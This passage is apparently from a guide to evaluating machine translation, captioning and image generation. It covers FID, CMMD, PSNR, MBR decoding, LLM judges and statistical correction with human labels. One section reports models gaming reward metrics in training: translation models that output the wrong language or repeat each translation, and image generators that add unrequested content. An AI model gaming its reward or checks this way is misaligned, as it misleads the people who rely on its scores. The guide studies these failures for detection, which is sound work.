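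Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a vision model trained without category labels, largely restored the agreement with people's judgments. The new score, FD-DINOv2, still took variety into account, so it ranked one version of the generator DiT below another whose images people had found less realistic but which were more varied.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) found a starker failure. Google's generator Muse refines an image over many steps, and they made a worse version by stopping it early. Both versions used the same 1,633 prompts and random starting points, so the pictures had nearly the same content. Three raters compared each pair.

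| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

CMMD is their replacement. It uses CLIP embeddings, and instead of summarising each set by a mean and a covariance, it compares images pair by pair. A function called a kernel, k, gives two images a value near 1 if their embeddings are close and a lower value if they are far apart:

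CMMD = 1,000 × (average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 × average k between the sets)

If the sets are alike, images are as close to the other set as to their own, and the terms cancel. With invented average similarities of 0.9950 within the real set, 0.9954 within the generated set and 0.9948 between them, CMMD is 1,000 × (0.9950 + 0.9954 − 2 × 0.9948), or 0.8. Unlike FID, CMMD does not systematically rise when the sample is small.

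The test covers only two versions of one generator, but it suggests that the fault lies in the Inception features, which both KID and FID use. KID also compares images pair by pair, with a different kernel, and it still gave the worse version the better score. Stein and colleagues likewise found that changing the distance formula hardly altered the ranking of generators, while changing the vision model did.

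### Successors to FID in current use

Even with better features, a mean and a covariance leave out most of what distinguishes one set of images from another. Chen started with random noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a set of 512 genuine photographs. Chen produced similar reversals with features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident, so the example matters most when somebody has optimised a generator for the score.

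A generator may also share features with the metric. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FD-DINOv2 and CMMD alongside FID. Its method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. In the ninth, which used SeFi-Image, a generator that works with DINOv2 features, its CMMD was 0.602, while two rival methods scored 0.559 and 0.579. The paper sensibly treats CMMD as the more independent measure in that case. For a generator built on CLIP, the same reasoning would favour FD-DINOv2.

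None of these distances can detect copying, so a generator that reproduced its training photographs would score very well. Stein and colleagues found near-identical copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10. They recommend searching for copies directly, because the automatic memorisation tests they tried were unreliable.

A set-level score is useful for developing a generator that should imitate a known collection, such as faces or street scenes. It is much less useful when the prompts ask for watercolours and logos but the reference set consists of photographs. It cannot help in deciding whether to accept a particular image.

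### When to use a paired reference image

Some image tasks have one correct output. A restoration program receives a blurred, noisy or damaged copy of a photograph and should recover the original. A compression program should return the image it was given. In both cases, an evaluator can use the original image as the reference for scoring the output.

The simplest measure is PSNR, which depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels. For pixel values from 0 to 255:

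PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and a higher score is better. LPIPS and DISTS compare features from a neural network, so they depend less on exact pixel values. *BPCLIP* (2025) lists the Spearman correlations of these metrics with human quality ratings on collections of deliberately distorted photographs.

| Metric | LIVE | TID2013 | KADID-10k |
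|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.873 | 0.687 | 0.676 |
| SSIM | 0.948 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.670 | 0.843 |
| DISTS | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.887 |

These correlations are far higher than those for prompt matching, because each distorted photograph has an exact original. They may not hold for generative restoration, which tends to add plausible but invented detail rather than blur or noise.

PSNR also rewards blur. Suppose a patch of gravel has equal numbers of pixels with values 0 and 100, and the damaged copy no longer shows which is which. If a program paints every pixel 50, its MSE is 2,500 and its PSNR is 14.2. If it instead paints realistic gravel, with 0s and 100s in random places, it is wrong by 100 on half the pixels, so its MSE is 5,000 and its PSNR is only 11.1. Most people would still prefer the gravel to a flat grey patch. *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in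 Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion* (2026) reports that some of its reconstructions gained PSNR and SSIM by smoothing the image, while LPIPS got worse.

Whether invented gravel is acceptable depends on the use. It is harmless in a holiday photograph, but an invented digit on a number plate or an invented shadow on a medical scan could do harm. In such cases the evaluator needs to check the important details against the original, whatever the average score is.

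FID cannot replace a paired comparison here, because a program could score well by returning sharp, realistic photographs of the wrong scenes. *Source-Anchored Visual Autoregression for Extreme Image Compression* (2026) reports FID only as supporting evidence and warns against reading it as a measure of each image's fidelity. It measures overall content with CLIP-I, the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. CLIP-I can confirm that a dog in the original is still a dog in the reconstruction, but it is weak on small details because CLIP itself is.

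Image editing can be scored with a mix of reference-based and reference-free methods. If the instruction is "make the cube green", the rest of the picture should stay as it was, so the original is a good reference for everything except the cube. A program that ignored the instruction would match the original cube perfectly. An evaluator can compare the area outside the cube with the original and ask a vision model whether the cube is now green.

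A paired reference makes little sense for an ordinary prompt, because many different images can satisfy it. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere, a correct image might differ from the reference in camera angle, lighting or background. Even a copy of the reference shifted a few pixels to the left could have a poor PSNR. An image of a blue cube on a red sphere, drawn from the same angle as the reference, would be wrong but would match it in everything except colour.

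## What happens when systems are tuned to the score

A score that agrees with people on ordinary outputs may stop agreeing once developers use it to improve a system. They can keep only the training examples that score highest, have the system generate many outputs and return the one with the best score, or train the system to raise the score directly. All of these can improve the outputs, but they also favour outputs whose scores are too high. Suppose a system generates 20 translations of equal quality, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will typically be about 3.7 points above the average, although that translation is no better than the rest.

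### Searching for the highest score

If a reference-free score is itself a generator, as Deutsch and colleagues argue, a system should be able to search for high-scoring outputs before it returns anything. They tested the idea with a different search for each of three metrics:

- For Prism-src, they used the metric's own translation model as the translator. They ran it with beam search, which builds a translation token by token and keeps the most probable partial versions.
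- For COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, they took several candidates from Facebook's WMT 2019 system and kept the one that scored highest.
- For QuestEval, they built a summary from the article's own sentences, adding whichever sentence raised the score most at each step.

In every language pair and on both summary collections, the search scored higher on its metric than all competing systems. For German to English, reranking by COMET-QE reached 0.478, while the best system entered in WMT 2019 scored 0.347.

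The "powerful cat" translation came from the Prism-src search. It scored −0.4, while the human translation with "hangover" scored −1.6 (higher is better). Another German sentence contained "mit Mann und Maus", an idiom for using every means available. The translation with the literal "with man and mouse" also scored −0.4, compared with −4.8 for the human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues then used each metric's top-scoring outputs as pseudo-references and scored the WMT systems against them with BERTScore. These BERTScore results had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores and 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores. A similar test on summaries gave 0.88 for QuestEval. A system therefore does well on one of these metrics largely by resembling the output that metric scores highest. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose how systems behave,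 but not to measure progress.

### How far the argument goes

The experiments show that reference-free scores are easy to raise, but they don't show how much quality suffers. Nobody rated the optimised outputs, because a fair comparison would have required people to rate the competing outputs again. Deutsch and colleagues instead used reference-based metrics, on which the optimised outputs often scored average or worse. The sentences chosen to raise the QuestEval score, for example, had low ROUGE-2 overlap with the reference summaries. Low scores like this are weak evidence that a summary is poor, because SummEval's experts had rated such references as less relevant than the first three sentences of an article.

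The high correlations with pseudo-references don't prove that the rankings were wrong. The pseudo-references for WMT 2026 ranked systems about as well as human references did. Deutsch and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no evidence that Prism-src ranked systems too high when their output resembled its own. The risk of misranking is greatest when a system becomes better than the pseudo-reference, because its improvements then lower its score.

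The three metrics also differed in how they scored human text. In German-to-English translation, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human reference. COMET-QE was less biased against human translations, probably because its training data included people's ratings of them. The bias therefore depends on how developers build a metric as well as on whether it uses a reference.

Developers can also tune a system to a reference-based score, because they have references for their training data. When no reference is available, the system can still approximate the score by using its own outputs as references.

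### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system generates several candidates, scores each one using each of the others in turn as the reference, and returns the one with the highest average score. "Risk" means a candidate's expected loss in quality if one of the others were the right answer.

The table applies MBR to three translations of the hangover sentence, with invented scores from a reference-based metric.

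| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "He isn't ill, he just has a bad hangover." | – | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B. "He is not sick, he only has a big hangover." | 0.80 | – | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| C. "He is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." | 0.40 | 0.55 | – | 0.48 |

The system returns B. If A had also said "cat", A and C would have raised each other's averages, and the system might have returned one of them instead. MBR favors candidates that agree with the others, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Deutsch and colleagues point out that MBR only approximates the score against a real reference, whereas a system can calculate a reference-free score exactly. Tuning to a reference-based score is therefore harder, but still possible.

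In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues measured how MBR changes scores. They used Tower, a language model for translation, to produce 20 candidates for each source. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The table shows the results for English to Chinese, including scores from BLEURT, another learned reference-based metric.

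| How Tower chose its output | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 81.16 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the outputs it had helped choose. In an ordinary comparison, a COMET gain of more than one point would suggest that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that an overestimate here. CometKiwi also rose when COMET-22 was used to choose the outputs. The two metrics were trained on the same human ratings, so a rise in one only weakly confirms a rise in the other.

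chrF also penalises harmless changes of wording, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones, so part of the COMET gain is probably real. But when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024, they found that using COMET for MBR had distorted its scores there too.

LLM judges have the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

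Using a metric only to select training data did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples that CometKiwi had selected from 10 million. This model beat one trained on a random sample on every metric they reported, including chrF, which rose from 24.4 to 26.6. A gain is more likely to be real when unrelated metrics all improve.

### Tuned systems at WMT 2025

In 2025, WMT used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding or reranked their outputs by a reference-free score. The organisers included LLM judges to reduce this bias, but some developers had already trained their systems on the same kind of judge, GEMBA.

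Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that might have been tuned to the score, which left mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table compares system-level agreement with human judgments before and after the exclusion.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.747 |
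| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | No | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Scores on COMET-22 and MetricX-25-QE improved by similar amounts, although only COMET-22 uses references. Scores from chrF and the two LLM judges hardly changed. The size of the improvement depended more on whether developers were likely to have tuned their systems to a metric, or to a closely related one, than on whether the metric used a reference.

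The sentinel improved most, although developers had little reason to tune their systems to it. It was trained on WMT ratings and built on the same language model as COMET-22, so the tuned systems may share a style that such metrics overrate. Some of the change may also come from the different mix of systems, since agreement fell for several small LLM judges. Even so, the results support the organisers' advice not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

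### Reinforcement learning on translation scores

In reinforcement learning, a system produces several outputs for each source, and a metric gives each output a score, called the reward. Training then makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Over thousands of rounds, even a rare mistake can become common if the metric scores it highly.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained the translation model LLaMAX on MetricX-24 without references, and the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. MetricX-24 can give high scores to text in the wrong language, as it did when it scored Russian above correct Kazakh. In one of the paper's examples, the model should have translated an English sentence into Chinese, but a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

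In an early experiment, a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 can accept a reference as part of its input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a matching reference.

Liu and colleagues then changed the reward. An output in the wrong language received −25. Otherwise the reward was:

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment F1

The alignment term measures how many words in the source and translation have a counterpart in the other text, so it penalises omissions and additions. A reward with the language check but no alignment term raised xCOMET from 65.7 to 70.8 on translations from a set of test languages, but lowered spBLEU, a version of BLEU, from 15.7 to 12.4. With both the language check and the alignment term, xCOMET reached 70.3 and spBLEU reached 18.1.

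People then compared translations from the original model and from the one trained with the full reward. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation 42% of the time and the original's 24% of the time, and found the two equal 34% of the time. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. Training on a reference-free score can therefore improve translations if other checks block the score's known failures. But people did not rate the models trained with the simpler rewards, so the human test does not show how much each check contributed.

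A reward with many parts can still leave gaps. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google trained Gemma 3 with several rewards, including MetricX-24 run without references, chrF and a naturalness judge. Google also trained it on translations that MetricX-24 had selected. For the largest model, the MetricX-24 error score fell from an average of 4.04 to 3.09, and it fell in all 55 language pairs tested.

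Professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs and found clear improvements in seven. For English to Marathi, the average MQM penalty fell from 4.7 to 3.1. For English to German, MetricX-24 improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' penalty went from 2.2 to 2.3 after training. The automatic and human tests used different texts, so the German figures are not exactly comparable. For Japanese to English, the penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the trained model mistranslated more names.

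COMET-22, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. This is some independent support, but less than it appears, because COMET-22 and MetricX-24 were both trained on WMT ratings.

TranslateGemma was trained with MetricX-24, which may also explain why the metric rated its pseudo-references for WMT 2026 so much more favourably than people did. Using the same metric to train a model and to select its outputs is likely to overrate that model.

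### Image generators trained on preference scores

Image generators tuned to a preference score are vulnerable because the score combines many qualities in one number. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, and separately on their own preference model, which had learned from about 5 million human votes. In both cases, the reward kept rising while image quality, as judged by AI models, soon levelled off and then fell.

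They saved versions of the generator during training and compared the best of them with the untrained generator. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the version trained on PickScore won 46% of comparisons and the one trained on their own preference model won 51%, where 50% means no improvement. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore version won 52% and the other won 42%. Another training method combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with extra stages that also rewarded correct objects or readable text. It won 29% with Gemini as the judge and 40% with GPT-5.4, so adding more scores to the reward did not solve the problem.

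Ban and colleagues got better results by adding checklists of what each prompt asked for and, when the user wanted strict adherence, what the image should leave out. They also examined 205 failures and found that images often contained garbled text nobody had requested or looked photographic when the prompt asked for another style. They trained a second version with detectors for these two faults. An image with a detected fault lost any positive preference reward, but avoiding the faults earned nothing. The win rate was 63% with this penalty and 53% when they instead rewarded images for passing the detectors.

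The final generator averaged the weights of the two versions. Visitors to the Arena website voted between images without knowing which generator had made them. Based on these votes, the final generator had an Elo rating of 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original, a lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. People voted only on versions trained with the combined reward, so the evidence against training on preference scores alone comes from AI judges.

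Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used human labels to test whether the scores miss visible defects. They collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. HPS, a preference score from the same series as HPSv2, was higher for the defect-free image in only 53% of pairs, and ImageReward was higher for it in 68%.

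When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but its prompt-matching scores fell. When they rewarded it for objects that a detector could find, prompt matching improved, but preference scores fell. Each reward produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. Combining the two rewards helped only partly.

Preference training can also reward irrelevant additions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPSv3 that was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added an unrequested person, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

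*Pref-GRPO* (2025) explains how some training methods make such errors worse. These methods subtract the average reward for a prompt from each image's reward, then divide by the standard deviation. If three images score 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299, the results are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A meaningless difference therefore affects training as much as a large one. In one experiment with HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became badly over-saturated after about 160 training steps.

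Tuning a model to CLIPScore can have subtler effects. After Qiu and colleagues trained a captioning model on it, the number of captions with the wrong gender rose slightly. An evaluator who looked only at the average CLIPScore would have missed this.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning that a system has been tuned to a metric is a rise in one family of metrics while others stay flat or fall. In the preliminary WMT 2025 results for English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best MetricX-24 and xCOMET scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind on both. Yet the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Tuning to MetricX-24 and xCOMET could explain the disagreement, but those metrics may also have failed to distinguish Egyptian from standard Arabic. The disagreement is a reason to have people read the translations before accepting either ranking.

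Scores far above those of good human outputs also call for a closer look. The COMET-QE search produced translations that scored well above the human references, even though, of the three metrics, COMET-QE was the least biased against human text. Such scores don't prove that something is wrong, because current systems can sometimes beat a reference.

Other signs are visible in the outputs. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX on MetricX-24 alone, its translations averaged 40 tokens, compared with 62 for the references. A language identifier would also have caught the output in the wrong language. Signs to check for in images include sudden changes in colour, repeated objects, and people the prompt did not mention. Comparing outputs from before and after training makes these changes easier to see.

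Some tuning leaves no obvious trace, so the evaluator also needs to know which scores the developers used to filter the training data, train the system and choose its final outputs. If they used the reported metric or a similar one for any of these, the reported gain needs support from human ratings or an unrelated metric.

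## Choosing a score and checking it with a small human sample

An evaluator can choose between the two kinds of score by answering six questions in order. When the answers conflict, the earlier ones usually matter more, because even a capable judge can't check an output against facts it doesn't have.

1. Does the source contain everything needed to judge the output? A photograph is usually enough to check a literal caption, and a document is enough to check whether it supports a summary, so a reference-free score can work. A question rarely contains its answer, and a news photo doesn't show who organised the event. Here the evaluator needs a reference or has to supply the missing facts, for example by adding a manual to the judge's prompt. Matters of taste need human judges.

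2. Are there few acceptable outputs or many? If there are few, even simple overlap with a reference works. If there are many, a high overlap score is much more informative than a low one. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had people check 1,455 distinct answers from question-answering systems. About 94% of the answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.5 were correct, but so were 71% of those below 0.5. For tasks like this, a better choice is a judge that uses the reference as a guide to the facts, or a rubric.

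3. Are the references better than the systems? An audit of a sample will show this. In the data that Chaganty and colleagues collected, raters accepted only 73.5% of the reference answers, about 2 points more than for the best system. One reference wrongly gave 37 to 41 weeks as the age at which a fetus's movements can be felt, and two systems that gave the same answer got a perfect ROUGE-L. Weak references are a strong reason to avoid overlap metrics, but a metric that also uses the source may still benefit from them. The English-to-German references at WMT 2024 ranked behind several systems, yet DiIanni and Deutsch report that xCOMET's segment-level agreement with people (PDP) was 0.443 with a reference and 0.397 without. For chrF it was 0.192, lower than the 0.223 of a sentinel that received only the candidate.

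4. Can the scoring model do the task? The evaluator can give a reference-free judge 30 sources with known answers and see how many it gets right. If it often fails, it needs a reference, and if there are no references, people have to do the scoring.

5. Did anyone tune a system to this score or a close relative? If so, the evaluator should choose a score from an unrelated family, whether or not it uses references.

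6. Will the score compare single outputs or whole systems? Filtering data and choosing among drafts require good segment-level agreement, usually without references. For ranking systems, a cheap metric may be enough, and a sample of human labels can correct for any consistent bias.

### Testing the choice on 100 pairs

Only human judgments on the evaluator's own data can show whether a score works on that data. A simple test is to draw 100 sources at random and take two outputs for each from the systems the score will be used to compare. Raters with all the information they need then pick the better output in each pair, and the evaluator counts how often that output also has the better score.

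If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy on n pairs is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

When agreement is near chance (p = 0.5), the standard error for n = 100 pairs is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A score that agrees with people on 65% of pairs is three standard errors above 50%, so it is almost certainly better than chance. But its true agreement rate could be from about 56% to 74%, and a trivial rule, such as picking the longer output, might do as well. The evaluator should test that rule on the same pairs.

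One hundred pairs are usually too few to choose between two working metrics. Suppose metric A agrees with people on 80% of pairs and metric B on 75%. Only the pairs where exactly one metric is right help show which is better. If A alone is right on 15 pairs and B alone on 10, the difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. Even if A alone were right on five pairs and B alone on none, two equally good metrics would produce a split that uneven one time in 16.

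When two metrics disagree this often, an evaluator would need about 400 pairs for a 5-point difference to reach twice its standard error, and nearly 800 for an 80% chance of detecting it. An evaluator with 100 pairs should treat the metrics as tied and choose the one that is cheaper or that systems are less likely to be tuned to optimize.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Five outputs for one source form ten pairs, but these carry less information than ten pairs from ten sources. Having a second person judge about half the pairs also helps, because it shows how much agreement is realistic.

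### Correcting an automatic average

Often the evaluator wants an average, such as the share of a system's answers that are correct. A judge can score every answer, but its average will be wrong if it is too lenient or too strict. People can label a small random sample without that bias, but the result is imprecise. The evaluator can combine the two by adding the judge's average error on the labelled sample to its overall average:

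corrected average = automatic average over all outputs + average of (human − automatic) over the labelled outputs

In an invented example, a support assistant has answered 2,000 questions, and a judge accepts 84% of the answers. People check a random 200 and accept 70% of them, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge is 12 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected acceptance rate for all 2,000 answers is 84 − 12 = 72%.

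The same result follows from starting with the human labels. The judge accepted fewer answers in the sample than overall (82% against 84%), so the sample was probably a little harder than usual, and the human average of 70% should go up. How far depends on how well the judge tracks people, which the weight λ accounts for:

corrected average = H + λ × (A_all − A_sample)

H is the human average, and the two A terms are the automatic averages. Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ is the covariance of the human and automatic scores divided by the variance of the automatic scores. If the judge in the example wrongly accepted 28 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 4, the correlation r is 0.60, λ is 0.72 and the corrected average is 71.4%.

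Statisticians call this method *control variates*. Chaganty and colleagues brought it to language evaluation and proved that, for a given correlation and level of rater noise, no unbiased method has a lower worst-case variance. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed a more general framework that also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight.

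The weight λ matters when the automatic score is poor. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting λ = 1 can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the human and automatic scores have equal variance and their correlation r is 0.3, an estimate that uses 200 human labels with λ = 1 is only about as precise as one from 143 human labels alone.

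### How much the correction saves

With unlimited automatic scores and the best weight on them, n human labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) human labels would give alone, where r is the correlation between the automatic scores and the human labels. For a limited pool of N outputs, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the equivalent number of labels as n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N)).

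| Correlation with human labels | Value of 200 labels, unlimited outputs | Value of 200 labels, 2,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 258 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 472 |

The gain is small unless the metric correlates highly with human ratings. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% of the labelling cost with metrics such as ROUGE-L, partly because raters disagreed. For overall summary quality, rater noise was as large as the real differences between summaries, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of labels. Measuring how much editing a summary needed, instead of asking for a rating, cut the relative noise to about a third but raised the cost per summary from $0.15 to $0.40.

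Language-model judges have not always done much better. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. Using GPT-4 as the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by 12.2% on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A much smaller model trained on votes about other chatbots reduced it by 24.8%. Newer judges may save more labels, but never more than half when the system under test is as good as the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* found even smaller savings in practice.

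Arawjo recommends the correction when r² is at least 0.4 (r of about 0.63) and advises against using the judge when r² is below 0.2 (r of about 0.45). By that rule, GPT-4 was not worth using as a judge in the chatbot comparison. The rule makes sense if the team would have to build a judge just for this, but if the automatic scores already exist, even a 12% saving takes almost no extra work.

An evaluator can plan a study by starting from the number of human labels it would need without a judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example where that number is 200 and r² is 0.70. The study then needs 65 human labels if it has 2,000 judge scores, or 100 if it has 400. More judge scores cannot reduce the number of labels below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. Labelling more of the outputs on which the judge is weakest saves at most another 13% in Kim's examples, so simple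 random sampling is a reasonable default.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The labelled outputs have to be a random sample of all the outputs. If people label only the answers that users complained about, the judge's error on those answers is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Standard versions of the method also don't allow the evaluator to use earlier results to choose what to label next, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to allow this.

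Arawjo advises tuning the judge on separate data from the labelled outputs used to check it, because even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt makes the judge look better on those outputs than it is elsewhere. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system, and never fewer than 15.

Each system also needs its own correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the biology answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 points. Correcting each score separately with PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference.

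The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When J is this low or differs this much between systems, it makes sense to collect more human labels and make a weaker claim.

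Scores that agree well with human ratings can still need the correction. Arawjo had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would consider good enough. A test on the raw model scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

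### An invented case: alt-text for a photo archive

A city archive wants descriptions of its photographs for blind visitors and is choosing between two captioning systems, A and B. The photographs show most of what a description should cover, but not the names of people and places. The catalogue has those names, so the archive adds each photo's record to the source.

The archive decides against a reference-based score because many different descriptions would be acceptable, and the only candidates for references are old catalogue captions, which name the event but rarely describe the scene. CLIPScore is also unsuitable because the new descriptions are long and B's developer used CLIPScore to filter its training data. The archive chooses a vision-language judge that receives the photo and the record. In a trial with planted errors, the judge flags most wrong names and counts.

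Staff compare the two descriptions for each of 100 random photos, following guidelines written with blind readers. The judge picks the same description as staff for 71 photos, while always picking the longer one would match staff on 58. The judge seems good enough to use, so the archive runs it on 2,000 photos, and it picks B for 64% of them.

On the 100 labelled photos, the judge chose B on 61 and the staff chose it on 54. The correlation between their choices is 0.41 and the best weight is 0.42, so the corrected figure is 54 + 0.42 × (64 − 61), or about 55%, with a margin of error of 9 points. The archive therefore can't yet tell which system is better. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 340 labels in total, compared with nearly 400 without the judge. If the systems are this close, the archive may reasonably choose the cheaper one instead of labelling more photos.

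### An invented case: answers to technical support questions

The support assistant in the earlier example has been proposed to replace an older one. A customer's question does not contain the solution, and the judge can't be expected to know the company's products. Each problem usually has only one or two correct fixes, which can be worded in many ways. These conditions favour a judge with a reference answer over an overlap metric or a judge without a reference.

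The company has past replies from its support staff to use as references. In an audit of 100 replies, 12 described menus that no longer exist, so an engineer checks the whole set against the current manual. The new assistant's developers trained it with a judge from one model family, so the company picks a judge from a different family. It then has people check both assistants' answers to the same 200 random questions.

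| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, all 2,000 answers | 76% | 84% |
| Judge accepts, 200 labelled answers | 75% | 82% |
| People accept, 200 labelled answers | 72% | 70% |
| Corrected average | 72.8% | 71.4% |

The new assistant is 8 points ahead in the raw scores, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. After correction it is 1.4 points behind, with a margin of about 7, so there is no good evidence that it is better. The company would have missed this if it had measured the judge's error only on the old assistant, where the judge was just 3 points too lenient.

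Engineers then read the 28 wrong answers from the new assistant that the judge accepted. Most give the right fix but add a step that does not exist. The company can add a criterion about invented steps to the judge's prompt, but it will need new labels to test the revised judge.

### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. A reader who has to decide whether to trust a score needs at least the following:

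- The exact version of the metric and its settings. For CLIPScore this includes the CLIP model, and for a judge it includes the model version, the full prompt and what the judge received with each output.
- Where the references came from: who or what wrote them, whether people edited machine output, how many there are per source, and how many errors an audit found.
- How well the score agrees with people on this data, including the name of the statistic, the number of labels, how the evaluator drew the sample, what the raters saw, and how well they agreed with one another.
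- Whether the average is raw or corrected, with a confidence interval. For a corrected average, the report should also give the correlation with human labels and state whether each system had its own correction.
- Any known use of the metric, or a related one, in building the systems.

If a reference-based and a reference-free score rank the systems differently, the report should give both. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, which might come from a bad reference, a mistake by the judge or a system tuned to one of the scores. People can look for the cause by reading about 50 of the outputs where the scores differ most. These outputs aren't a random sample, so the evaluator should leave their labels out of the corrected average.
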